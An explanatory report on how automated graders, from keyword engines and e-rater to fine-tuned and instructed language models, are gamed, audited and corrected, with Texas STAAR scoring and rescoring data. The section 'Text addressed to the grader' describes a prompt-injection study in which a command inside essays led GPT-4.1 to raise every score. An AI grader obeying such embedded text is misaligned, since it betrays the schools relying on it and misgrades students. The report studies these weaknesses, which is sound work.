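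In 2020 a student named Lazare, who had just started junior high school, got 50 out of 100 for a first short answer in history. The grade arrived within seconds, so Lazare's mother, the historian Dana Simmons, suspected that a program had given it. According to The Independent, Simmons found by trial and error that the program gave high scores to two full sentences followed by a list of possible keywords.

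The Verge gave the example, reproduced by Slashdot, of an Edgenuity question about the advantage Constantinople's location gave the Byzantine Empire. Lazare's list of keywords included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China". Answers of this kind received full marks. Privacy International notes that other students got perfect scores by copying the question into the answer box.

Listing likely keywords worked because of a rule Edgenuity had published. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reports that, on certain questions, an answer got 0 per cent with no keywords and 100 per cent with at least one. On others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Under the first rule, a student could get full marks by listing likely words without understanding them, but nothing for a correct explanation that used different words. Short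 answers were only a small part of students' work on the platform, so the trick would have had a smaller effect on their overall grades.

Other short-answer programs seem to have had similar weaknesses. In a controlled study, Higgins and Heilman (2014) tested three open-source programs that had done best in a public competition. They lengthened students' answers, reused words from the question, or added general academic vocabulary. Some of these changes had a large effect on the programs' performance, but the size of the effect varied greatly between programs. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could predict a program's weakness from its design alone, so developers would have to test each one.

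### Do ordinary students gain?

Lazare's case shows that a child can game a simple program with a little help from a parent, and students have also found tricks that work on essay engines. Ravitch (2018), in *robo grading student essays is garbage*, quotes a report by the American broadcaster NPR on students who wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a high-scoring five-paragraph essay. Others padded their essays with long quotations from the reading passage or the question. Copying a paragraph is very close to the tactic that worked best in the 2001 study, but no researcher had explained the engine to these students. A state official told NPR that programmers changed the code after each discovery and that the state thought it was now "catching most things".

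These reports show that some ordinary students gained, but not how many or by how much. Students whose tricks failed are less likely to appear in the news. The experiments measured scores precisely, but used invited writers, a text generator or automatic changes to essays instead of ordinary students. A better test, which none of the studies described here ran, would teach these tactics to a random half of a group of students, then have both the engine and human raters score everyone's essays. If the coached students' machine scores rose more than their human scores, the difference would be the gain from gaming.

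The gain also depends on how a test uses the machine score. Perelman points out that, by 2020, ETS stated on its website that the GRE averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed. A sound essay with some padding might benefit from this rule, but nonsense would not, because a human reader would reject it. If a human gave the padded essay a 4 and e-rater gave it a 4.5, and ETS treated these scores as close enough, the average would be 4.25.

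Perelman argues that such gains would go mainly to wealthier students, because coaching companies know which features e-rater measures and charge for their courses. ETS stated on its website that GRE scoring emphasised critical thinking over grammar and mechanics, so a student who relied on that guidance might concentrate on an argument that e-rater could not assess. This is a plausible source of unfairness, but Perelman gives no figures comparing the scores of coached and uncoached students.

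## Are language-model graders harder to fool?

Language-model graders resist some of the tricks that worked on e-rater, but much depends on how developers build them. A model fine-tuned on human scores ignored pompous nonsense, yet gave much higher scores to essays that repeated themselves. A system that uses GPT-5 models to analyse short answers gave slightly lower scores to repeated answers. Models that follow written instructions also have a weakness that earlier engines lacked, because a student can include instructions in an essay about what score to give.

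### Early neural scorers

Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, tested four neural scorers and EASE, the feature-based engine that BABEL had also fooled. They changed up to 25 per cent of each essay in a public collection of school essays by adding song lyrics, false facts or lines from political speeches, or by deleting or shuffling sentences. Human readers lowered their scores for the altered essays by about three to four points on a ten-point scale, but the programs, on average, scored 32 per cent of the altered essays higher than the originals.

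Scores rose more often when the added text lengthened an essay than when it replaced part of the original, so length was probably one reason for the increases. The programs also gave credit to computer-generated nonsense. In one published example, the five programs gave a BABEL essay between 2 and 5 points on a six-point scale.

### Repetition and padding

Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, ran similar tests at ETS on a more accurate scorer. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on 15,528 essays from the PERSUADE collection, and it reached a QWK of 0.87 on 10,356 others. They then altered all the test essays in several ways and had the model score them again.

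Walsh and Ivan made comparable changes to their 545 short answers about handling social situations. Their GPT-5 system had given the original answers an average score of 3.11. The table shows how each change moved the average. A dash marks a change the researchers did not test.

| Change to the text | Fine-tuned DeBERTa (scale 1–6) | GPT-5 system (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text repeated once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
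| Whole text repeated twice | +1.28 | – |
| Paragraph of meaningless formal prose added | −0.05 | – |
| Sentence restating the situation added | – | +0.01 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | – | −0.02 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | – | +0.17 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 | – |
| Paragraphs put in random order | −0.06 | – |
| All words put in random order | −2.10 | – |
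| Answer paired with a question about another skill | – | −1.42 |
| Answer paired with another question about the same skill | – | −0.73 |

Repetition was also the most successful tactic against e-rater in 2001, and it worked just as reliably on DeBERTa. Nearly 80 per cent of the essays gained at least one point when Ravindran and Choi repeated them once. When they repeated the essays twice, about half gained one point and another 40 per cent gained two. Essays that human raters had given a 3 rose by an average of 1.49 points with two repetitions, which could turn a fail into a pass. Essays given a 6 gained almost nothing, because 6 is the top of the scale.

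DeBERTa's high QWK did not reveal this failure on repeated essays. Ordinary collections contain hardly any documents with the same essay pasted in twice, so a scorer can agree closely with human raters on normal essays and still fail badly on repeated ones. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found three kinds of gaming that could get fine-tuned graders in medical education to give credit for wrong answers.

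The GPT-5 system probably resisted repetition because it scores an answer on specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a disagreement, and a second copy of the answer contains no new ones. The GPT-5 models identify these behaviours, and a regression trained on human ratings weights them to produce the score.

Even the stock phrase raised the average score by only 0.17 points. That is not much more than the 0.10 points gained by randomly changing, deleting or inserting letters at a rate of one character in ten, and typing errors do not improve an answer. The spread of scores also narrowed when Walsh and Ivan added the phrase, as it would if weak answers gained most.

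These results show that a system using language models can resist padding, but they may not carry over to essays, because the answers averaged only 54 words and the test was not meant to measure writing quality. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

### Do language models give credit for length?

A fine-tuned scorer can learn from its training scores to give credit for length, just as a feature-based engine can. Nothing in its training makes it check whether a longer essay contains more ideas.

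An instructed model has not learned from those scores, and the effect of length on its own scores varies. Kucia and colleagues cite earlier research that found verbosity bias, a preference for longer texts, in language models used as judges.

Very small models can give too little credit for length. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested models with fewer than three billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary home computer. In eleven of twelve set-ups, the models' scores fell relative to human scores as essays got longer. Padding would be a poor tactic against these models, but only because they are poor graders. A formula that used only essay length agreed with the human scores better than any of the models did, with a QWK of 0.523.

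A correlation between length and score does not prove that padding works. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows why with answers written by AI models. For each of six language-model graders, the typical correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, and both sets averaged about 0.87 out of 1.

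To see how both results can hold, suppose a rubric gives one point for each of three causes of a war. One writer uses 20 words per cause and another uses 50. Each writer's answers get longer and score higher as they cover more causes. But if both writers cover all three causes, one uses 60 words and the other uses 150, and both get three points because the grader gives credit only for the causes.

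The same caution applies to the newest evidence from universities. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared human marks with those from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on psychology exam answers from three British universities. The models gave higher marks to longer answers and to those with more complex sentences, more varied vocabulary and more links between ideas. These effects were small, and varied vocabulary was the best predictor of the models' combined mark. The same features had almost no relationship with human marks.

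That difference gives students a reason to try a thesaurus, but the study did not test whether it would work, because the researchers only measured features of existing answers. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, rewriting the answers at very different reading levels had only a small effect on scores. The average was 2.89 at the lowest level, about third grade, and 3.22 at the highest, first-year university. A student who replaced a few words would presumably gain much less than that 0.33 points.

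### Nonsense, shuffled text and off-topic answers

DeBERTa was good at detecting some kinds of nonsense. Shuffling all the words in an essay lowered scores by an average of 2.10 points, and by an average of 4.29 points for essays that human raters had given a 6. A scorer like Page's, which largely ignored word order, would have given the shuffled essays nearly the same scores as the originals.

Shuffling paragraphs lowered scores by only 0.06 points, even though an argument usually makes less sense when its conclusion comes before its reasons. Ravindran and Choi treated each line break as a paragraph boundary, so essays typed as a single block stayed the same, and the effect on multi-paragraph essays may be somewhat larger. The result still suggests that the model's scores depended little on how an argument develops.

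The model also gave no credit for impressive vocabulary out of context. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the average score by 0.09 points, and adding ten words typical of low-scoring ones, mostly misspellings, lowered it by 0.13. These effects were similar, so the model seems to have responded more to the presence of a stray list than to the words in it. Adding the paragraph of meaningless formal prose lowered the score by only 0.05 points.

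For the GPT-5 system, the best evidence comes from answers with random typing errors. At an error rate of 30 per cent, a human can barely read the text, but the average score was 2.98, compared with 3.11 for the originals. At 50 per cent, when hardly any meaning is left, the average fell to 1.70. The scores therefore depended on how much meaning the system could still recover from the text. BABEL's essays succeeded in nearly the opposite way, with correct sentences that had no meaning.

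The system was less strict with answers to the wrong question. Only 35 per cent received the lowest possible score when the new question tested a different skill, and 13 per cent when it tested the same skill. The same-skill answers averaged 2.38, even though they discussed other people and other events. That average includes weak answers as well as strong ones, so a student who memorised a strong general answer about teamwork might score higher with it than with a poor answer to the actual question.

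Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company sells AI judges to schools, write that they have tried to think like hackers and cannot find a way to get an undeserved top mark. They also say they still have to test deliberate attacks. Their failure to think of a method is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, especially since many students will be looking for ways to fool the AI judges.

None of these experiments tested a current general language model on a full-length BABEL essay. Both systems lowered their scores sharply when a text lost its meaning, which suggests that such a model would give a BABEL essay a low score. A harder test would be an essay that makes sense but contains little thought, which is what most students who pad their work would hand in.

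### Inconsistent graders and predictable ones

A grader can be unreliable without being easy to game. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that a language model's agreement with the correct grades fell after researchers added typing errors or extra words to short answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement the most. In some cases, the model marked a right answer wrong because the new word changed the meaning or did not fit the grammar. This is a serious fault, but students can't use it to raise their scores.

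Gaming pays only if a change usually moves the score up. Imagine two graders that respond to the same added paragraph:

| Grader | Score rises by 1 point | Score stays the same | Score falls by 1 point | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 50% of essays | 0% | 50% of essays | 0 |
| Predictable | 80% of essays | 20% of essays | 0% | 0.8 |

The inconsistent grader changes more scores, but a student who adds the paragraph is as likely to lose a point as to gain one. The same student usually gains points with the predictable grader and never loses any.

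Singla and colleagues found that one neural scorer raised about half of the altered essays' scores and lowered the other half by similar amounts. In one set of tests, EASE raised the scores of 80 per cent of the essays, though often only slightly. Repetition raised DeBERTa's scores by a large and predictable amount. One repetition added an average of 0.93 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so nearly every student who tried it would have benefited.

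Inconsistent scoring helps students who can submit an essay several times and keep the best result. If small edits shift the score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of five versions scores on average about 0.6 points above the essay's usual level. A school can prevent this by counting only one submission.

Consistent marking does not protect against gaming either. When OpRaise had its three models mark the same 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. If such a grader gives too much credit for varied vocabulary, it will do so consistently. The three models also agreed with each other more closely than with the human markers, so a tactic that worked on one might work on the others.

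### Preference for AI-written prose

Instructed models may also favour a certain kind of writing because of their general training. They learn from huge amounts of text, much of it edited, and developers then train them further to produce answers people like. A student might gain from this preference by having a chatbot write or polish an essay.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for an Estonian school-leaving exam and then grade them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points, and the average was 26.95. It gave students' essays an average of 18.2 with the same grading instructions, while human raters gave those students an average of 13.95.

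The 20 essays GPT-4.1 wrote may have deserved their high marks. Its writing instructions included advice based on the rubric, while the students had written under exam conditions. No human scored the 20 essays, so the result does not show that GPT-4.1 unfairly favored its own writing.

Human readers can prefer AI-written essays too. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three university students of Korean gave to 24 essays by language models and six by schoolchildren. On a 100-point rubric, the models' essays averaged 71.79 and the children's 53.44. Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 45 per cent of the gap. The children did better on creative content and natural Korean phrasing, although the readers disagreed widely about both.

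The human preference in that study was 18 per cent of the scale, while the gap between GPT-4.1's scores for its own essays and for the students' was 32 per cent. The comparison is very rough, since the two studies used different languages, rubrics and writers. Park and Han's readers had also learned to recognise AI-written essays before scoring, which may have influenced their scores. But human graders can clearly produce a gap between AI and student essays too.

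*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises other research in which language-model scorers tended to rate GPT-written text higher than human writing. It also cites research that found self-enhancement bias in language models used as judges, meaning that they tended to favour their own output.

A fair test would pair AI-written essays with student essays that had received the same score from several human raters who did not know who wrote them. If a machine gave the AI essays higher scores, it would be biased toward them relative to the human raters. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so the size of any unfair advantage is unknown.

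Fine-tuning may not remove preferences that a model picked up in general training. Gemma, the model tested in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had learned a lot about English before it was fine-tuned on scored essays. Preferences from that earlier training could explain the part of the first-language gap that does not reflect real differences in quality.

### Text addressed to the grader

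A language model prompted to grade essays receives the grading instructions and the student's essay as one piece of text. Developers can mark where the essay begins, but the model may still treat a command in the essay as part of its instructions. A student could exploit this by adding a sentence meant for the model, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

Karjus and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 100 essays by Estonian ninth-graders. They added the same short command to each essay, telling the grader to give full marks, and had GPT-4.1 score the essays with and without it. The command raised the total by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay's score rose, by 2 to 16 points.

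Most essays still fell short of full marks with the command. Across all the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1's normal average was about 17.8, roughly 9 points below full marks, and the command added about 70 per cent of those missing points. The effect may have been uneven because GPT-4.1 scored nine parts of the rubric in separate requests and could follow the command in some but not others.

The average gain was 24 per cent of the scale, close to the 26 per cent that DeBERTa gave for repeating an essay twice. The two weaknesses have different causes. DeBERTa produced a number directly from the essay and had no written instructions that a student could override. GPT-4.1 could follow a detailed rubric without learning from scored essays, but this ability to follow instructions also left it open to the student's command.

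The experiment estimates the gain only for an unprotected grader, because the grading instructions did not tell GPT-4.1 to ignore commands in the essay. The researchers tested only one command, and a more carefully written one could produce a larger gain. The gain could also be smaller with a newer model, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025.

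## Do human checks and technical corrections protect students?

Human checks catch many of the errors that scoring programs make on borderline or unusual answers. They work less well when a program assigns a wrong score with high confidence, or when human raters share its bias. A small set of human-scored essays is enough to correct how harshly or leniently a language model scores on average, but this correction leaves any gap between student groups in place.

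### Check scoring

Under the GRE's check scoring, a second human read an essay if the first human score and the machine score differed by more than half a point. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, but the first reader gives it a 3. If the machine score is 4.0, the two scores differ by a full point, so a second reader scores the essay. If that reader gives it a 4 and the test averages the two human scores, the student gets 3.5 instead of 3.

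A human check fails when the machine makes the same mistake as the reader. In an invented example, human readers give an essay a 3 a quarter of the time, a 4 half the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. One machine scores it fairly at 4.0, while another marks it down for the writer's dialect and gives it 3.4. Second readers give it a 4 on average.

| First reader's score | Chance | Average result, fair machine (4.0) | Average result, biased machine (3.4) |
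|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 3.5 (second reading) | 3.0 (no second reading) |
| 4 | 50% | 4.0 (no second reading) | 4.0 (second reading) |
| 5 | 25% | 4.5 (second reading) | 4.5 (second reading) |
| **Overall** | | **4.00** | **3.88** |

The biased machine's score never counts towards the student's result, but it still lowers that result by about 0.12 points on average, because it leaves the harsh human score unchanged. This reduction is a fifth of the machine's error of 0.6 points.

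In this example, a machine score of 3.8 would lead to second readings in the same cases as a score of 4.0, so an error of 0.2 points would do no harm. The average gap for African American writers on the GRE argument essay was 0.2 points, so the example supports ETS's view that check scoring protected them. But some essays can have much larger errors even when the average gap is 0.2 points.

Check scoring also requires a human to read every essay, so it saves much less money than letting a program score most essays alone.

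### How Texas divides the work

Texas uses a cheaper arrangement for its annual school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an engine scores every written answer in English. Human readers also score at least a quarter of these answers, and their scores replace the engine's. Humans score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

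The most detailed evidence is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an evaluation of 9.7 million answers on the reading tests. Humans gave the final score on about 28 per cent of them. The answers reached human readers in three ways:

- The system chose 9.6 per cent of answers at random.
- It sent 16.4 per cent because the engine had low confidence in its score.
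- It sent 2.3 per cent because the text or the score looked unusual.

### Low-confidence answers

The engine calculates how likely each possible score is. If it finds a 2 and a 3 almost equally likely, its choice between them is not very reliable. A separate statistical model uses these likelihoods to estimate whether the engine's score will match a human's. The 10% of answers with the lowest estimates go to human readers. The share sent to humans was higher in 2024 because the state's contractor retrained the engine after the test, and each version flagged its own set of answers.

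The method does find difficult answers. The engine gave the same score as humans on 87.1 per cent of short answers chosen at random, but on 72.5 per cent of low-confidence ones. Agreement between two human readers also fell, from 84.8 to 78.9 per cent.

However, many large disagreements occur on essays the engine scores with high confidence. In the agency's figures for the tenth-grade essay, engine and human scores for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, differed by at least two points on 12.2 per cent of randomly chosen essays and 21.6 per cent of low-confidence ones. About 15 per cent of essays were low-confidence, so these account for roughly 3.2 of the 12.2 percentage points (0.15 × 21.6). The remaining large disagreements, about three-quarters of the total, were on essays that this check would not have sent to a human. In the other grades, the same calculation gives between about 50 and 70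 per cent.

Some of these disagreements are human errors. But the calculation shows that the engine's confidence only partly indicates whether its score is right. If the engine has learned to give low scores to essays in a certain dialect, it may do so with high confidence.

### Unusual text

In spring 2024, fixed rules gave about 10 per cent of the essays an automatic zero, and no human checked those scores before the state reported them. In third grade the figure was nearly 16 per cent. The most common reasons were that an essay had fewer than nine words, or that at least 80 per cent of it matched the reading passage, question or directions. Other rules covered blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", text mainly in Spanish and text copied over and over.

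These rules block some of the simplest tricks, such as pasting the question into the answer box, but a student who knows a rule can avoid it, for example by copying 70 per cent of an essay instead of 80. Detectors of abnormal text share this weakness. The one ETS built for BABEL essays, for instance, would probably miss ordinary padding.

Other flags send essays to a human reader, including one for words that were absent from the engine's training answers. Agency officials told The Texas Tribune, a news site, that answers with a lot of slang or words from another language would go to humans so that the engine did not penalise students for unusual answers. Human readers gave a zero for ideas to between 97 and 100 per cent of the essays with this flag, depending on the grade. The flag therefore seems to have found mostly unscorable text, and there is little sign that it sent good essays containing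 slang or Spanish to a human.

A flag for unusual scores was more useful. It picked out very short essays with more than the minimum score, and essays that the engine's two models scored more than one point apart. Of the flagged essays for the fifth-grade task, humans gave 36 per cent a zero for language conventions and 15 per cent full marks. The engine's score was a poor guide to the quality of such essays, so it was worth having a human read them.

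### Random audits

A random sample includes essays the engine scored with high confidence, so it can reveal errors that the other checks miss. The table shows the average SMD for several groups across the eight essay questions in spring 2024. A positive figure means the engine scored the group higher than humans did.

| Group | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | +0.03 | −0.01 |
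| Latino students | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| White students | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Low-income students | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| English learners | +0.04 | +0.01 |

These figures are good evidence that, on average, the engine did not add a large penalty for any of these groups. The differences varied more on individual questions. On the third-grade essay, the engine's conventions scores were 0.15 standard deviations below the human ones for white students, 0.09 below for Black students and 0.08 below for Latino students. Texas accepted differences of up to 0.15 for every group, although the ETS limit for individual groups is 0.10.

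The audit measures bias much more precisely for large groups than for small ones. Suppose the difference between machine and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, in the same units as the SMD. With 4,400 essays by Black students in the sample for one grade, the margin of error is about ±0.015. If only 200 students in that grade speak a certain first language, the sample will include about 20 of their essays and the margin will be ±0.22, so the audit could miss a serious bias against them.

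Audits can also show when an engine no longer fits the answers it is scoring. In 2024 the contractor retrained every model on human-scored answers from that spring's test, then rescored all the answers. According to The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026), the agency says it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine's scores differ too much from human scores.

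David DeMatthews, an education researcher at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that people tend to stop checking such systems over time. Regular public reports would help outsiders judge whether that has happened. The most recent reading test evaluation on the Texas Education Agency's list of studies covers spring 2024.

### Rescoring on request

Districts can also ask for a human to rescore an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports a rapid rise in requests for the reading tests:

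| Spring | Rescoring requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21 per cent of the number of requests. The engine had given 58 per cent of those scores and humans the rest.

Districts choose which answers to submit, so the 21 per cent is not an error rate. They pay $50 for a request if the score stays the same, which gives them good reason to pick answers that look underscored. According to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, a higher score counts towards a school's official rating only if the district makes the request in time. This gives schools another reason to submit answers by students just below a passing score.

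The published results also leave out scores that were too high. Rescoring reportedly cannot lower a score, but the agency's 2023 description leaves this unclear, stating only that the fee is waived if the score "changes". Either way, a district would be unlikely to pay to challenge a generous score.

Some scores would rise by chance even if both readers were human. In spring 2024, two readers gave an essay the same score for ideas between 60 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on the grade. If half of their disagreements were upward, a second reader would raise between 16 and 20 per cent of randomly chosen scores. That is close to the 21 per cent for rescoring requests, though the comparison is rough because the requests also included short answers and Texas combines two readers' scores on each essay.

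The split between 58 and 42 per cent does not show whether the engine or human readers made more mistakes. That depends on how many of the submitted answers each had scored, which the state has not reported. Here are the results for two possible mixes:

| Share of requests first scored by the engine | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 43% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

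The engine looks much better than human readers in the first case and worse in the second. In 2024 it gave about 72 per cent of all final scores on the reading tests. If that share was the same in 2026, the engine accounted for a smaller share of the increases (58 per cent) than of the scoring. But the answers that go to humans include many borderline ones, where a second reader is more likely to disagree.

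### What rescoring means for students and districts

Rescoring can change whether a student passes a test. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that one Dallas high school submitted 59 students' tests for rescoring, and 22 received higher scores. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

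Access to rescoring depends on the district. Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests for rescoring in 2025, and about a third of the scores rose. If the state charged $50 for each test whose score did not rise, the bill was more than $160,000. A student with the same essay in a district with less money or fewer staff might never get a second reading.

The agency argues in its defence that humans still guide the scoring and that a fully human system would be slow and expensive. It estimates that human scoring would need four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. About 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and less than 0.5 per cent of their open answers changed score, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026).

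The random audit is a better guide to the engine's errors than the 0.5 per cent, which is not an error rate because nobody asked for a second reading of most answers. In 2024 the engine's scores for ideas differed from the human scores by two or more points on 7 to 13 per cent of essays, depending on the grade, although human error caused part of that difference.

The agency also had to explain why zeros rose in December 2023, when it first used the engine. It pointed out that most students who take the December test are retaking it after a low score, and that a new rubric allowed zeros for weak answers as well as blank ones. But the superintendent of Lewisville, where some students take the test for the first time in December, also saw many more zeros, so retakers cannot be the whole explanation.

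Evidence from the following spring supports the agency. In all eight grades, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human readers did on the randomly chosen essays. In fifth grade, for example, the engine gave zeros to 38 per cent and humans to 47 per cent. These figures exclude the automatic zeros and do not show how the engine performed in December.

Some STAAR score corrections do not involve the engine. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes a separate review of questions that ask for a word, number or phrase, which the engine does not score. That review gave about 27,200 students extra credit.

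### The English-proficiency test

Texas also uses automated scoring on TELPAS, the test that English learners take each year until they show they are fluent. In 2018 the state switched from a conversation with a teacher to a computer test, in which students speak into a microphone and a program scores most of the answers. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) found that about half of the students in grades 4 to 12 received the top speaking score in the four years before the change, compared with only about 10 per cent since.

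The program may not be the cause, because the test changed at the same time. Students now have to talk to a computer and give long answers in academic language. The agency replied that results often shift when a state starts evaluating students in a standardised way. Some teachers may have been generous to students they knew.

The rescoring results give more reason to suspect the program on TELPAS than on STAAR. Among the speaking tests that the state reviewed, 13 per cent got a higher score in 2022 and 9 per cent did in 2023. The program had originally scored more than 95 per cent of the tests that improved. Humans had been checking 17 to 23 per cent of speaking and writing answers, so the program's share of the increases was larger than its share of the scoring. The mix of requests is again unknown, and districts submitted less than 1 per cent of all tests for review.

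Edith Treviño, a consultant who helps students prepare for TELPAS, worries that the program penalises fluent students who have an accent or use a few words of their first language. The state could test this by having trained raters score a random sample of recordings without seeing the program's scores, then comparing the two sets of scores by accent. Even a small penalty would matter, because a low score can keep a student in remedial English classes and out of advanced courses.

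### Utah and Australia

Utah introduced automated scoring more gradually. A state official told NPR in 2018 that humans had at first read every essay the program scored. Once the state was satisfied with the results, it let the program score most essays alone and sent the unusual or borderline ones, about 20 per cent, to humans. Starting with a full set of human scores lets a state measure the program's errors before students' scores depend on it, but does not protect against tricks that students discover later, such as copying a paragraph.

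In January 2018, Australia's education ministers rejected the test authority's plan to introduce automated marking for the writing part of NAPLAN, the national school tests. Teachers' unions had objected to the plan, and Perelman had written a critical report for one of them. Human marking prevents students from gaming a program, but it keeps the cost and inconsistency of human raters.

### Correcting a language model's severity

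Language-model graders can be much more severe or lenient than human raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each model scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them.

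The correlation between model and human scores did not show this difference, because a correlation stays the same if a grader takes 100 points off every essay. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model.

The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave them. But the 219-point difference between models does not depend on those scores. On English essays from the 2012 competition, the models' average scores differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while those of the two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent.

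The direction of the error varies too. GPT-4o gave American school essays low scores, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than humans did, so no single adjustment would suit all models and essays.

A school can estimate how many points to add to or subtract from a model's scores by having humans and the model score the same sample of its own essays. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. The models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of ten essays, 162 with thirty and 160 with a hundred. The correction removed the average difference between human and model scores but did not fix the models' errors in ranking the essays.

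Those remaining mistakes can still decide whether a student passes. Imagine 1,000 students whom Amazon's Nova Lite marks at the same rates as in the study, with a pass mark of 600:

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 560 | 10 |
| After the correction | 100 | 160 |

The correction helps a great many students, but the model still gives 260 of them the wrong result compared with the human scores.

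Adding the same number of points to every score also works only if the model is equally harsh on weak and strong essays. On two of the four English essay questions, the models were harsher on the better essays, so this adjustment would overcorrect the weak essays and undercorrect the strong ones. On one of the other questions, the models were harsher on the weaker essays. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays slightly further, to 154 points.

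### Why one adjustment leaves a group gap

Suppose 80 per cent of a school's students are in group A and 20 per cent are in group B. The model scores both groups too low, but group B's scores are further off.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference between the groups' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.80 | 3.40 | |
| Model average | 3.00 | 2.30 | |
| Model's error | −0.80 | −1.10 | 0.30 |
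| Model average plus 0.86 | 3.86 | 3.16 | |
| Remaining error | +0.06 | −0.24 | 0.30 |

The average error for the whole school is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.86 points, so the school adds 0.86 to every score. The overall average is now correct, but group B is still 0.30 points worse off than group A. A school that checked only the overall average would miss this gap.

Adding more points for group B would close the gap between the averages, but it would give students from different groups different scores for identical essays. It might also help students who don't need the correction. Suppose the whole gap comes from a dialect that only a quarter of group B uses in essays, and those students each lose an extra 1.2 points while the rest lose nothing extra. Adding 0.30 points for everyone in group B would leave the dialect writers 0.9 points short and give their classmates 0.3 points they had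 not earned.

Sunkavalli could not test for gaps between groups because the essay collections had no information about the writers' backgrounds. A school that wants to find such gaps needs human-scored essays from each group. Ten essays are enough to estimate overall severity, but finding group gaps takes many more.

### New versions of a model

An adjustment for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

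| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant, but they had no consistent direction. Sonnet's scoring became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its writing scores could have fallen sharply even if the students wrote just as well.

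A school that wants to avoid a switch may not be able to keep the old version. During the study, the hosting service withdrew the researcher's access to Sonnet 4, so the researcher could not use it to score the English essays.

A school can detect these changes by rescoring a fixed set of essays with each new version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time, while detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about a hundred. After detecting a change, the school has to estimate a new adjustment. With a hundred human-scored essays per version, the false 133-point decline almost disappeared on average, and in 95 per cent of cases the remaining error was within 13 points.

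Twenty essays are too few to show whether a new version scores a particular group differently. If a tenth of a school's students are English learners, only about two of the essays would be theirs. The new version could match the old one's overall average but have a larger gap between groups.

### Changing the instructions or the training data

Better grading instructions can address the cause of an error instead of adjusting the score afterwards. Describing dialect features to GPT-4 reduced its bias, but telling other models to ignore grammar did not stop them from lowering scores for it. Schools therefore have to test whether an instruction works.

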